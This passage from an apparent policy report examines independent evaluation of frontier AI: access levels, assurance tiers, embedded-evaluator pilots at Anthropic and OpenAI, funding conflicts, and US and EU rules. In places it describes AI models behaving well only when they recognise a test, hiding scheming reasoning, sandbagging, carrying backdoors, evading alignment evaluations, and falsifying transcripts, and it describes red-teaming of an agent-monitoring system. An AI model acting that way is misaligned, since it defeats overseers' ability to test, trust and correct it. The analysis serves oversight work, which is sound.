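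A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that each of two evaluators misses a certain danger 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same mistakes, both will miss it 20% of the time, and hiring another evaluator achieves nothing. More generally, if their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss the danger is:

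P(both miss) = 0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

With ρ at 0.5, this is 12%, three times the figure for unrelated mistakes.

The evidence that the networks overlap is stronger than the evidence that this has changed any finding. People may also agree because the evidence has persuaded them. A shared fear of catastrophe would be unlikely to make evaluators lenient about catastrophic risk, and might make them too quick to see it. They are more likely to neglect other dangers, or to use the same doubtful methods as the developers because everyone they know uses them.

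The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from researchers and evaluators, asks companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and to let evaluators publish where they disagree with one another and with company staff. Publishing these disagreements would show readers whether the evaluators really think differently. But if the company chooses all the evaluators, it can still pick several that broadly agree with it.

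Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic science, where laboratories can mix test cases with known answers into an analyst's ordinary work. An AI evaluator might unknowingly receive a model with a planted flaw. This would catch carelessness and some kinds of bias, but not a danger that nobody had thought to plant. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good way yet to measure ideological conflicts of interest.

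### Scarce specialists and a wider remit

One could reply to Kalkar and colleagues that catastrophic risks should come first because few people can evaluate them. Thurnherr and colleagues note that few people can currently design biosecurity evaluations. If a new verification body also had to check AI tutors in schools, hiring software and energy use, it might do all its checks superficially. Developers could welcome a long list of easy checks that took attention away from a few difficult ones.

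Kalkar and colleagues propose a partial answer: approving each organisation only for particular kinds of work. A specialist in classroom AI would have no authority to test a model's hacking ability, and virologists would not spend their time evaluating homework software. But the different kinds of work would still compete for money, engineers skilled at elicitation, and the attention of regulators and developers' staff.

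Their own criteria also favour giving priority to catastrophic risks, since they would decide which systems need independent checks partly by how severe and reversible the harm could be. In a survey they cite, respondents thought IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse" or existing oversight was inadequate. A bad tutor harms pupils, but a school can replace the tutor after a term, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen once it is released. Independent checks before release are therefore most urgent for catastrophic risks, while evaluators can learn about many everyday harms by monitoring a product in use. That monitoring still needs its own funding and staff, or limited resources will become an excuse for never doing it.

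### Who may accept the risk?

All of this concerns who is most likely to estimate a risk correctly, which is a separate question from who can legitimately accept it. Suppose a developer correctly calculates that releasing a model would raise the chance of a deadly attack this year by one in 100,000. An outside evaluator could not improve the estimate. But many of the people in danger would never use the model or share in the profits, and they have not authorized the company to accept the risk for them.

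Companies often impose risks on strangers without asking their permission. Carmakers do this to pedestrians, but they sell cars under safety rules that elected governments can tighten, and pedestrians have a say in choosing those governments. Legitimacy therefore requires that someone answerable to the public set the limits and that people have a way to challenge those limits, but not that the public vote on every AI model.

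Replacing the developer with an independent evaluator does not solve this problem, because the public did not choose METR either. Kalkar and colleagues would treat an evaluator's findings as "evidence, not verdicts". Lawmakers would decide which risks need independent evaluation, and regulators and courts would decide how to act on the results. Evaluators' expertise would then not give them the power to decide which risks everyone else must accept. But a legitimate process can still produce a bad decision. For example, a democratic legislature could approve a dangerous model because it relied on a developer's mistaken estimate.

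People also disagree about what "safe" means. In Tech Policy Press, Wang compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* included discrimination among the harms that safety should prevent. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor later vetoed, was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could satisfy either standard and fail the other, so even an accurate test cannot show which standard to use.

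Opinion polls offer limited guidance. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed development. In another survey, 56% trusted independent experts to develop the rules. These results suggest that people want outside checks and are fairly happy to leave the details to specialists, but they do not show what chance of disaster people would accept in exchange for better medicine.

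### How affected people could take part

People can contribute local knowledge long before anyone decides what risk to accept. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a 2025 international exercise in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute helped test AI agents. The institute's researchers built new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. A developer in San Francisco might not have known which frauds to test, even if it could have paid for a translation.

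Others could help run the tests. Kalkar and colleagues describe a proposal by Waters, a co-author, to include people with disabilities in the teams that look for flaws and to test products in the homes and workplaces where people will use them. For the medical chatbot, patients could help choose the cases and say which mistakes would make them stop seeking care. These contributions improve accuracy as well as legitimacy.

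Weidinger and colleagues warn, however, that taking part in an evaluation takes time and work, and that some communities may not want to be included if it means surveillance. Checking whether a chatbot serves ethnic or sexual minorities equally well may require collecting sensitive information about them and sorting them into fixed categories that do not fit. A company could also invite a few people to speak for millions and then present their approval as everyone's. Paying participants would ease some of the burden but would not make them representative.

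Biological weapons put almost everyone at risk, but few people should see the most informative test results. A randomly chosen panel of citizens could still discuss how much extra risk to accept for faster medical research, using estimates from experts who disagreed. The panel would have to take those estimates partly on trust. It would also leave out most of the people at risk, since a pathogen released in one country can spread to all the others.

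People can also report harm after a model's release. Weidinger and colleagues want organisations to log incidents and give those affected a quick way to seek redress. A patient may notice dangerous advice well before a health authority sees it in its statistics, but can report it only if the hospital has disclosed that a chatbot wrote the advice and explained where to complain.

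## How much access and independence does an outside evaluator need?

An outside evaluator can fail because the developer gives it too little access, or because reporting what it found could hurt its own interests. A university researcher who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account is independent of the developer but sees only what any customer sees. Boeing's authorized representatives had access to almost everything, yet some of their most serious concerns never reached the FAA.

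Access and independence can also conflict. As long as outside evaluation is voluntary, the developer decides who gets deep access and for how long, so the evaluators with the deepest access have the most to lose by offending the developer.

### Three levels of access to a model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. Each covers what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they have.

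At the lowest level, evaluators have "black-box" access, which means they can send the model requests and read its replies but cannot look inside it. They still get much more access than a customer, because they can read the model's reasoning, turn off the filters that block dangerous requests, and test a version without the training that makes it refuse. They can find abilities that standard methods reveal, but will probably catch only the more obvious weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues think this level of access may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

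The middle level adds "grey-box" access, which lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. This may bring out abilities that prompting does not. Evaluators can also see the probability the model gives to each next token. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of beginning a forbidden answer, an evaluator who asked 100 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), but one who could read the probabilities might notice it on the first attempt. The company also explains in detail how it ran its own tests. This level might suit a model that is much more capable than its predecessor.

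At the highest level, called "white-box" access, evaluators can examine and alter the model's internal calculations and read the company's full test reports and transcripts. They may be able to find signs that a model is underperforming on purpose, or find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently. Black-box testers could easily miss a backdoor even if they had seen all the training data, because they would have to stumble on the trigger. Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed model, but they considered the middle level of access "clearly within reach" for developers.

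All three levels assume at least 20 working days, the period that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as adequate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Hundreds of pages about a model are also of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them.

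### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness makes shallow access less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model deceives its users in 10% of real tasks of a certain kind. It recognises 80% of test scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those, but treats the rest as real work. The tester will then see:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised) = 10% × 0.2 = 2%

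Running 10,000 tests instead of 100 would make the 2% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. The tester could try to correct the estimate by counting how often the model writes that it might be in a test, but the correction would be too small if the model sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it.

Evaluators with deeper access can also look for the problem by testing versions of the model that the developer saved during training. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's written mentions of being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during training meant to improve its abilities. They also cite a warning from Apollo Research that signs of scheming (covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to follow instructions) can increase partway through training and then disappear from view, because the model stops stating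 its reasoning openly. An evaluator with the earlier versions could see the rise and investigate what in the training caused it, even when the finished model gives no reason for suspicion.

An evaluator can also read records of models' work inside the company, since ordinary work is less likely to look like a test to a model. This requires access to the company's systems as well as to the model.

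Even full access does not guarantee a good test. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although the model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had full access to the model, so the weakness was in the evaluations.

### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator who has studied every calculation inside a model still does not know whether the company's managers listen to their safety staff. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system or company by one part of it. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far an auditor has looked beyond the model and how much the auditor has taken on trust.

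| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Tests one system for a few weeks, with some internal documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, reading decision records and interviewing staff | Problems in areas it did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
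| AAL-3 (high) | Stays for years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Assumes the company may be cheating, and inspects its hardware, tamper-evident records and premises | Entirely new ways of cheating, hardware that someone compromised before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

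Suppose a company says it followed its own procedure before releasing a model. An AAL-1 auditor would read the procedure and largely accept the company's word that staff had followed it. At AAL-2, the auditor would check the records of the release decision and repeat a sample of the tests behind it. An AAL-3 auditor would have watched the company make the decision. At AAL-4, the auditor would also try to rule out that the company had a more dangerous model it had told nobody about.

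Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 was not yet feasible. Countries might eventually need AAL-4 to check each other's compliance with an agreement. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company could improve its report by hiding the worst evidence.

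Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from greater demand for audits. But the AAL scale also shows the limits of the audits evaluators currently sell, because a reader who knows that a favourable report reached only AAL-1 will not mistake it for proof that the company is well run.

### Two pilots inside developers' offices

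In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators usually work at the developer's offices, with roughly the same access to systems, documents and staff as employees who do similar work. They can test safeguards in operation and ask the engineers who built them about anything that looks odd. Nuclear and bank supervisors have worked this way for decades, but AI evaluators first tried it in March 2026.

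That month, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its AI agents. METR (2026) reported several previously unknown vulnerabilities, though none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic fixed one serious fault within 24 hours of hearing about it. METR thought another would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that working on site helps.

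The arrangement was weaker as public oversight. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and only some of METR's own staff saw even a redacted version. The pilot covered only part of one safeguard. In its account, METR doesn't mention any test of whether the right people acted on the monitors' warnings, or describe any formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix a fault.

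The second pilot followed an accident, the Hugging Face breach. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI to investigate how its agents had behaved during the breach. They planned to spend two days but stayed for six, because they had questions about the records and asked for a more complete set. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to read, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. That analysis cost around $400,000.

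The investigators could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and they found that agents had falsified some of what remained. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the project.

These pilots show that embedding is practical and can uncover faults that a company has missed, but they are weak evidence of how it would work across a whole company over several years. Some of Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates also seem too low, since the AI analysis alone in the OpenAI investigation cost more than their lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit.

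### Seven choices about embedding

Charnock and colleagues identify seven things that a developer and an embedded evaluator have to settle.

| Choice | Options | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, model alignment, or other areas | The first three as a minimum |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as comparable employees |
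| How long to stay | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When to investigate | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Ongoing work, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms to agree | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All four, before work starts |
| What to publish | Nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
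| Where to take serious concerns | No set procedure, a senior employee, the board, or government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

If the developer decides when to invite evaluators, it may do so mainly when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule removes that choice but gives staff time to tidy up before each visit. Nuclear and food inspectors deal with this by arriving unannounced, but an AI company might need notice to vet evaluators and prepare secure equipment. Evaluators who are always there mostly avoid these timing problems, and they can also check whether a repair still works after the company has changed its systems.

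Charnock and colleagues also want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, by when, and why they reject any others. That would help with the silence that Casper and colleagues found after most significant findings.

The plan is weakest when the board does nothing. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should eventually be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body, but concede that this may be hard to arrange while embedding is voluntary. They also want contracts to protect evaluators' right to blow the whistle. Such contracts would give an evaluator's employees some protection when they report a danger, but would not ensure that anyone acts on the report.

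### The pledges and the minimum conditions

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access, desks in its offices and company laptops. Altman then made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing their companies to specific terms, according to Charnock and colleagues.

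On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum published the conditions it thought would make such pledges credible. More than 100 people signed its letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It has five conditions:

- **Independence.** The developer must not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment that depends on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest.
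- **Variety.** Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and views.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak to the developer's board without going through management. The developer gets a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
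- **Protection from retaliation.** Developers should not sue or otherwise punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that will survive them.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and be able to talk to staff privately.

These conditions would rule out the worst arrangements, but they still let the developer choose its evaluators. A company could pick the most lenient qualified evaluator without owning it or tying its fees to the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor.

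Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding will make evaluation on frontier companies' terms seem normal. That is a reason to have other evaluators as well as embedded ones, rather than to give up embedding, because the schools and hospitals that use a company's products cannot discover whether an AI agent escaped its controls during a test. The Forum also says in its letter that embedding should not replace other evaluators.

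### Who should pay?

On the day the Forum's letter appeared, Anthropic announced a partnership that tests the letter's first condition. The consulting firm Accenture will embed evaluators at Anthropic to test its models and safeguards and assess alignment. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, but says that pooled or government funding would be better.

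Anthropic's openness about the arrangement doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. As a large firm, Accenture could survive without Anthropic's money, but the team doing this work might not. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has some interest in those clients trusting the models. But few nonprofits could hire hundreds of evaluators quickly, and a large firm has a reputation in other fields to protect.

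Making the fee independent of the findings helps only with the current contract. An auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Financial regulators and professional bodies often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that such a limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are few companies. If an evaluator's only income were equal fees from five developers, each would supply 20% of it.

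METR avoids the problem by relying on donations. It says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But donors can lose interest or have priorities of their own.

Kalkar and colleagues propose to separate the people who pay for evaluation from those who carry it out by putting the money into a common fund, which would select and pay qualified evaluators. They want evaluators to be financially independent without burdening taxpayers, so most of the money would presumably have to come from industry. A developer that disliked a report could not cut off funding to the organisation that wrote it. This resembles the central fund in the Gujarat experiment, where auditors became far more honest, although that reform also assigned auditors at random and checked their work.

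The fund would move the conflict of interest rather than remove it. Whoever ran it would decide which evaluators to approve and which risks to spend money on, and developers would have a strong incentive to influence those decisions. If contributions were voluntary, a company could also threaten to stop contributing.

The cost looks manageable. If continuous assessment cost $20 million a year for each of five developers, several times what Brundage and colleagues expect, the total would be $100 million. That is a quarter of the $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest. Persuading companies to give up control of the money is harder. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's largest announced arrangement still relies on direct payment.

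### Who decides what the public reads?

Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to the Forum's conditions. In October, the company gave six METR employees access comparable to its own staff's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both descriptions are accurate, and the dispute over publication centres on the difference between them. Kalkar and colleagues think tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluation.

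The first major report under the new arrangement, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, came out three weeks after the company announced METR's access. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, explaining that it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely. It also had the right to reveal that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

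This is better than a silent redaction, because readers know how much they are taking on trust. But the redaction is still a serious limit, because METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

A ban on redacting findings just because they are unflattering would not have changed this. Amodei had proposed such a ban, but would let a company withhold commercially sensitive information, and the Forum makes an exception for intellectual property. The best evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research will often be a description of how it does so, which would be valuable to competitors. Publishing it could also increase the danger by helping other developers move faster.

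For this kind of risk, the most useful safeguard may be a second expert reader rather than a longer public report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A government institute could also examine the hidden evidence and state publicly whether it agreed with the evaluator. The public would still have to trust someone, but would no longer rely on a single organisation that depended on the company for access.

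### What developers and evaluators risk

Deep access exposes dangerous material and trade secrets to more people. An evaluator who visits several developers may unintentionally pass ideas between them, and evaluators are targets for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

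Embedding reduces some of these risks and increases others. If evaluators work in the company's offices on its computers, the company does not have to send them credentials or secret files over the internet. Lawyers in patent cases already inspect an opponent's source code on locked-down machines and take no copies away. But evaluators who work in the office also overhear conversations, and employees may tell them things unrelated to safety.

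Cooling-off periods address both the loss of secrets and the temptation to please a future employer. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators might have to wait before joining either the developer they assessed or its competitors. An evaluator under this restriction could be less of a risk than an employee who is free to leave for a rival, but it would also make recruitment harder in a field already short of people. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of AI companies take narrow technical roles in an audit, but not lead it.

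Outside evaluators can also create legal trouble for developers. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. Evaluations of AI models may likewise produce evidence for future lawsuits, a risk that competitors avoid by keeping evaluators out. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the developer about a legal demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but they cannot guarantee that the court will grant it. Voluntary evaluation therefore puts the companies that agree to it at a legal disadvantage, which is one of the better arguments for applying the same rule to all developers.

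Staffing may be the main limit on outside evaluation. The six METR employees at Anthropic cannot spend the same hours testing another developer's models. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

Like resident nuclear inspectors, embedded evaluators may come to share their hosts' assumptions. Rotating them regularly would help, but each new evaluator would have to learn a complicated company from scratch. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who do not work at the developer could regularly review the embedded team's findings, but the contract would have to allow it. The terms of the March pilot did not let most of METR see even the redacted report, so they could not have done such a review.

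### Researchers whom nobody invited

Some researchers test models without asking the developer. They have the independence that embedded evaluators struggle to keep, because the company did not choose them, does not pay them and cannot edit their reports. But a developer that catches someone trying to break its safeguards may not be able to tell a researcher from a criminal, and might close the person's account or threaten to sue.

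In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of "safe harbour" to protect people who do this work in good faith. The legal one would be a promise not to sue them, and the technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already recommends that organisations do something similar for ordinary software by publishing a policy on security testing, treating research that follows it as authorised, and promising not to sue.

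Safe harbours are cheap and can protect far more people than a developer could host in its offices. They suit research into ways round a public chatbot's safeguards, or into harms that appear only in particular languages or communities. They would not help anyone study a model before its release, test it without safeguards or find out how the company responds to warnings. They could also protect attackers who claim to be researchers, so a policy has to set limits, such as requiring people to report dangerous flaws privately first and not to touch other users' data.

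Embedded evaluators also need legal protection, and Charnock and colleagues propose writing a safe harbour into the evaluators' contracts. An embedded evaluator can negotiate terms before starting work, while an uninvited researcher depends on whatever protection the company or the law already offers.

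## What do laws and agreements now require?

Illinois has passed a law that will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028. For now, the strongest requirement to involve outside evaluators is in the European Union's code of practice, which companies can decline to sign. Other measures either let developers report on themselves or establish approved evaluators that developers are not required to hire.

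| Measure | Who must be evaluated? | By whom? | With what access? | With what consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signatories' most advanced models, with two exceptions | Independent external evaluators, as well as the company | "Adequate" access, which can include a model's internal workings | The European Commission can demand information or access, or recall a model |
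| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers | The developers themselves | No outside evaluation required | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Nobody | Verifiers designated by the state, and registered auditors | Whatever the customer agrees to | Unregistered auditors may not offer audits |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (2026) | Nobody, but companies can volunteer | Up to five approved verifiers | Whatever the company agrees to | A verified company gains support for its case in civil lawsuits |
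| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Competent, financially independent auditors | The law sets requirements | The law sets rules for publishing results |
| White House Accord (2026) | The six companies that signed | External auditors whom the companies hire | No stated terms | A committee of the company's board should see that problems are fixed |

### The European code

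The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil those duties. Companies can also use other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company could therefore refuse to sign the Code and argue that its own evaluations are enough, but it would still have to satisfy the Act.

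Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept a firmer commitment than the "as appropriate" clauses in their own safety frameworks. Appendix 3.5, quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, requires them to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to running their own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A company can go without outside evaluators if there is already proof that the model is comparably safe, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

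Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. Testing every minor update would waste scarce specialists' time, and suitable evaluators may not be available. But a company could also fail to find evaluators because it started looking late or offered them too little access. The exception for comparable models could be applied too broadly, since each of ten successive models might closely resemble the one before while the tenth is far more capable than the first.

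The institute's examples of adequate access include access to a model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is close to the white-box access that few evaluators have had. These are only examples, though, and Charnock and colleagues complain that the code does not specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. A company and its evaluator could disagree in good faith about whether a particular model requires all of these kinds of access.

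Each company, rather than an outside evaluator, also decides whether its model is safe enough, using criteria for acceptable risk that it writes into its own framework. The code requires the company to describe whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed, but does not require it to give them any influence.

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now ask for information, demand access to a model or recall one. No American measure in the table grants powers this strong, although by December 2026 the Commission had held them for only four months.

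The number of companies the code should cover is also uncertain. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and estimates suggest that hundreds of models could pass that mark within a few years. The drafters asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models. If the Commission does not, many companies may be able to say truthfully that they could not find an evaluator.

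### California's disclosure law

Under California's SB 53, developers design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have some power to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning. Legislators who act too early may lock in bad policies, but if they wait, the public may face serious risks without protection. A law that makes companies disclose more would give legislators better evidence for the next one. The report adds that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois.

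California nearly adopted a stricter law. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits by independent assessors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists other differences. SB 1047 would have given companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Before training a model, companies would also have needed safety protocols and a way to shut it down. SB 53 also dropped requirements to disclose testing, even though the law relies on disclosure.

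The penalties differ even more. SB 1047 would have capped them at 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. In a hypothetical case, a company spends $500 million on computing for a model and could earn an extra $20 million by breaking a rule. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would leave this profitable even if the state always caught the company. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been $50 million, so breaking the rule would have lost money on average if the chance of getting caught was above 40% (20 ÷ 50). This example leaves out damage to the company's reputation and the possibility of several violations at once, but a fine as small as SB 53's works mainly as a public rebuke.

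### Approved evaluators without compulsory customers

In September 2026, California enacted two laws meant to increase the supply of evaluators. Under SB 813, an organisation can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO). It must show expertise, independence and documented methods. According to Kalkar and colleagues, would-be IVOs have until 2028 to get this designation, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Developers don't have to use an IVO or a registered auditor.

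The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that SB 813 also has the agency convene working groups to set standards, and that AB 1405 bars unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits. A specialist in AI governance told CIO Dive that California had taken a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. Setting standards and registering auditors before requiring more audits makes sense given the shortage of evaluators, but the supply will not grow by itself if few companies want to pay for audits.

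In May 2026, Connecticut created a voluntary pilot that lets the state choose up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against standards that the state sets. A company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This incentive might attract careful companies, but it could also attract companies that expect lawsuits and want the most lenient verifier.

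Other legislatures have been more tentative. Virginia commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and the Transparency Coalition expects the state's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. An Ohio bill would let the attorney general license IVOs and revoke a licence if the holder lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

Of these states, only Illinois requires audits. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the developer hires them. Financial independence could rule out shareholdings and consulting contracts, but it will mean less if the audit fee is the auditor's main income.

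### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Microsoft, Amazon and China's developers are not among the signatories. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported the text in detail. Each company agreed to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

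1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

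The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". But as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

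The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials met the companies. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* set these dates:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

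An auditor hired in December may therefore have to wait a month for the companies' own minimum standards. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord also does not define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise even if it hired the firm that had designed its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but anyone can confirm the complaint by reading the accord, which is about two pages long.

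It is just as unclear what should happen after a bad finding. The board committee should ensure that the company fixes the problem, but nothing in the reported text requires the company to delay a release, tell the government or publish the finding. If managers dispute the auditor's evidence and the board sides with them, the auditor has no one else to take it to. This arrangement would not have helped much at Boeing, where insiders knew about the danger but the regulator did not.

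### Following a plan and measuring a danger

An auditor can check whether a developer did what it promised, or test whether its model is dangerous. Suppose a company's framework requires ten biology tests before release, and extra safeguards if the model scores above 70%. Staff run the tests, the model scores 65%, and the company releases it. An auditor checking compliance would look at the records and pass the company. An auditor testing for danger might use better scaffolding and get a score of 85%, or find that a model scoring 65% can already help a novice make a weapon.

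The accord calls mostly for the first kind of check. Its external auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company decides how they should operate. The December statement describes the auditor's job more broadly, as monitoring "model safety", so a company could ask its auditor to do more than the accord requires.

The EU code requires outside evaluators to test the model itself, but the company still decides how much risk is acceptable. In Connecticut, the state makes that decision, though only for companies that volunteer.

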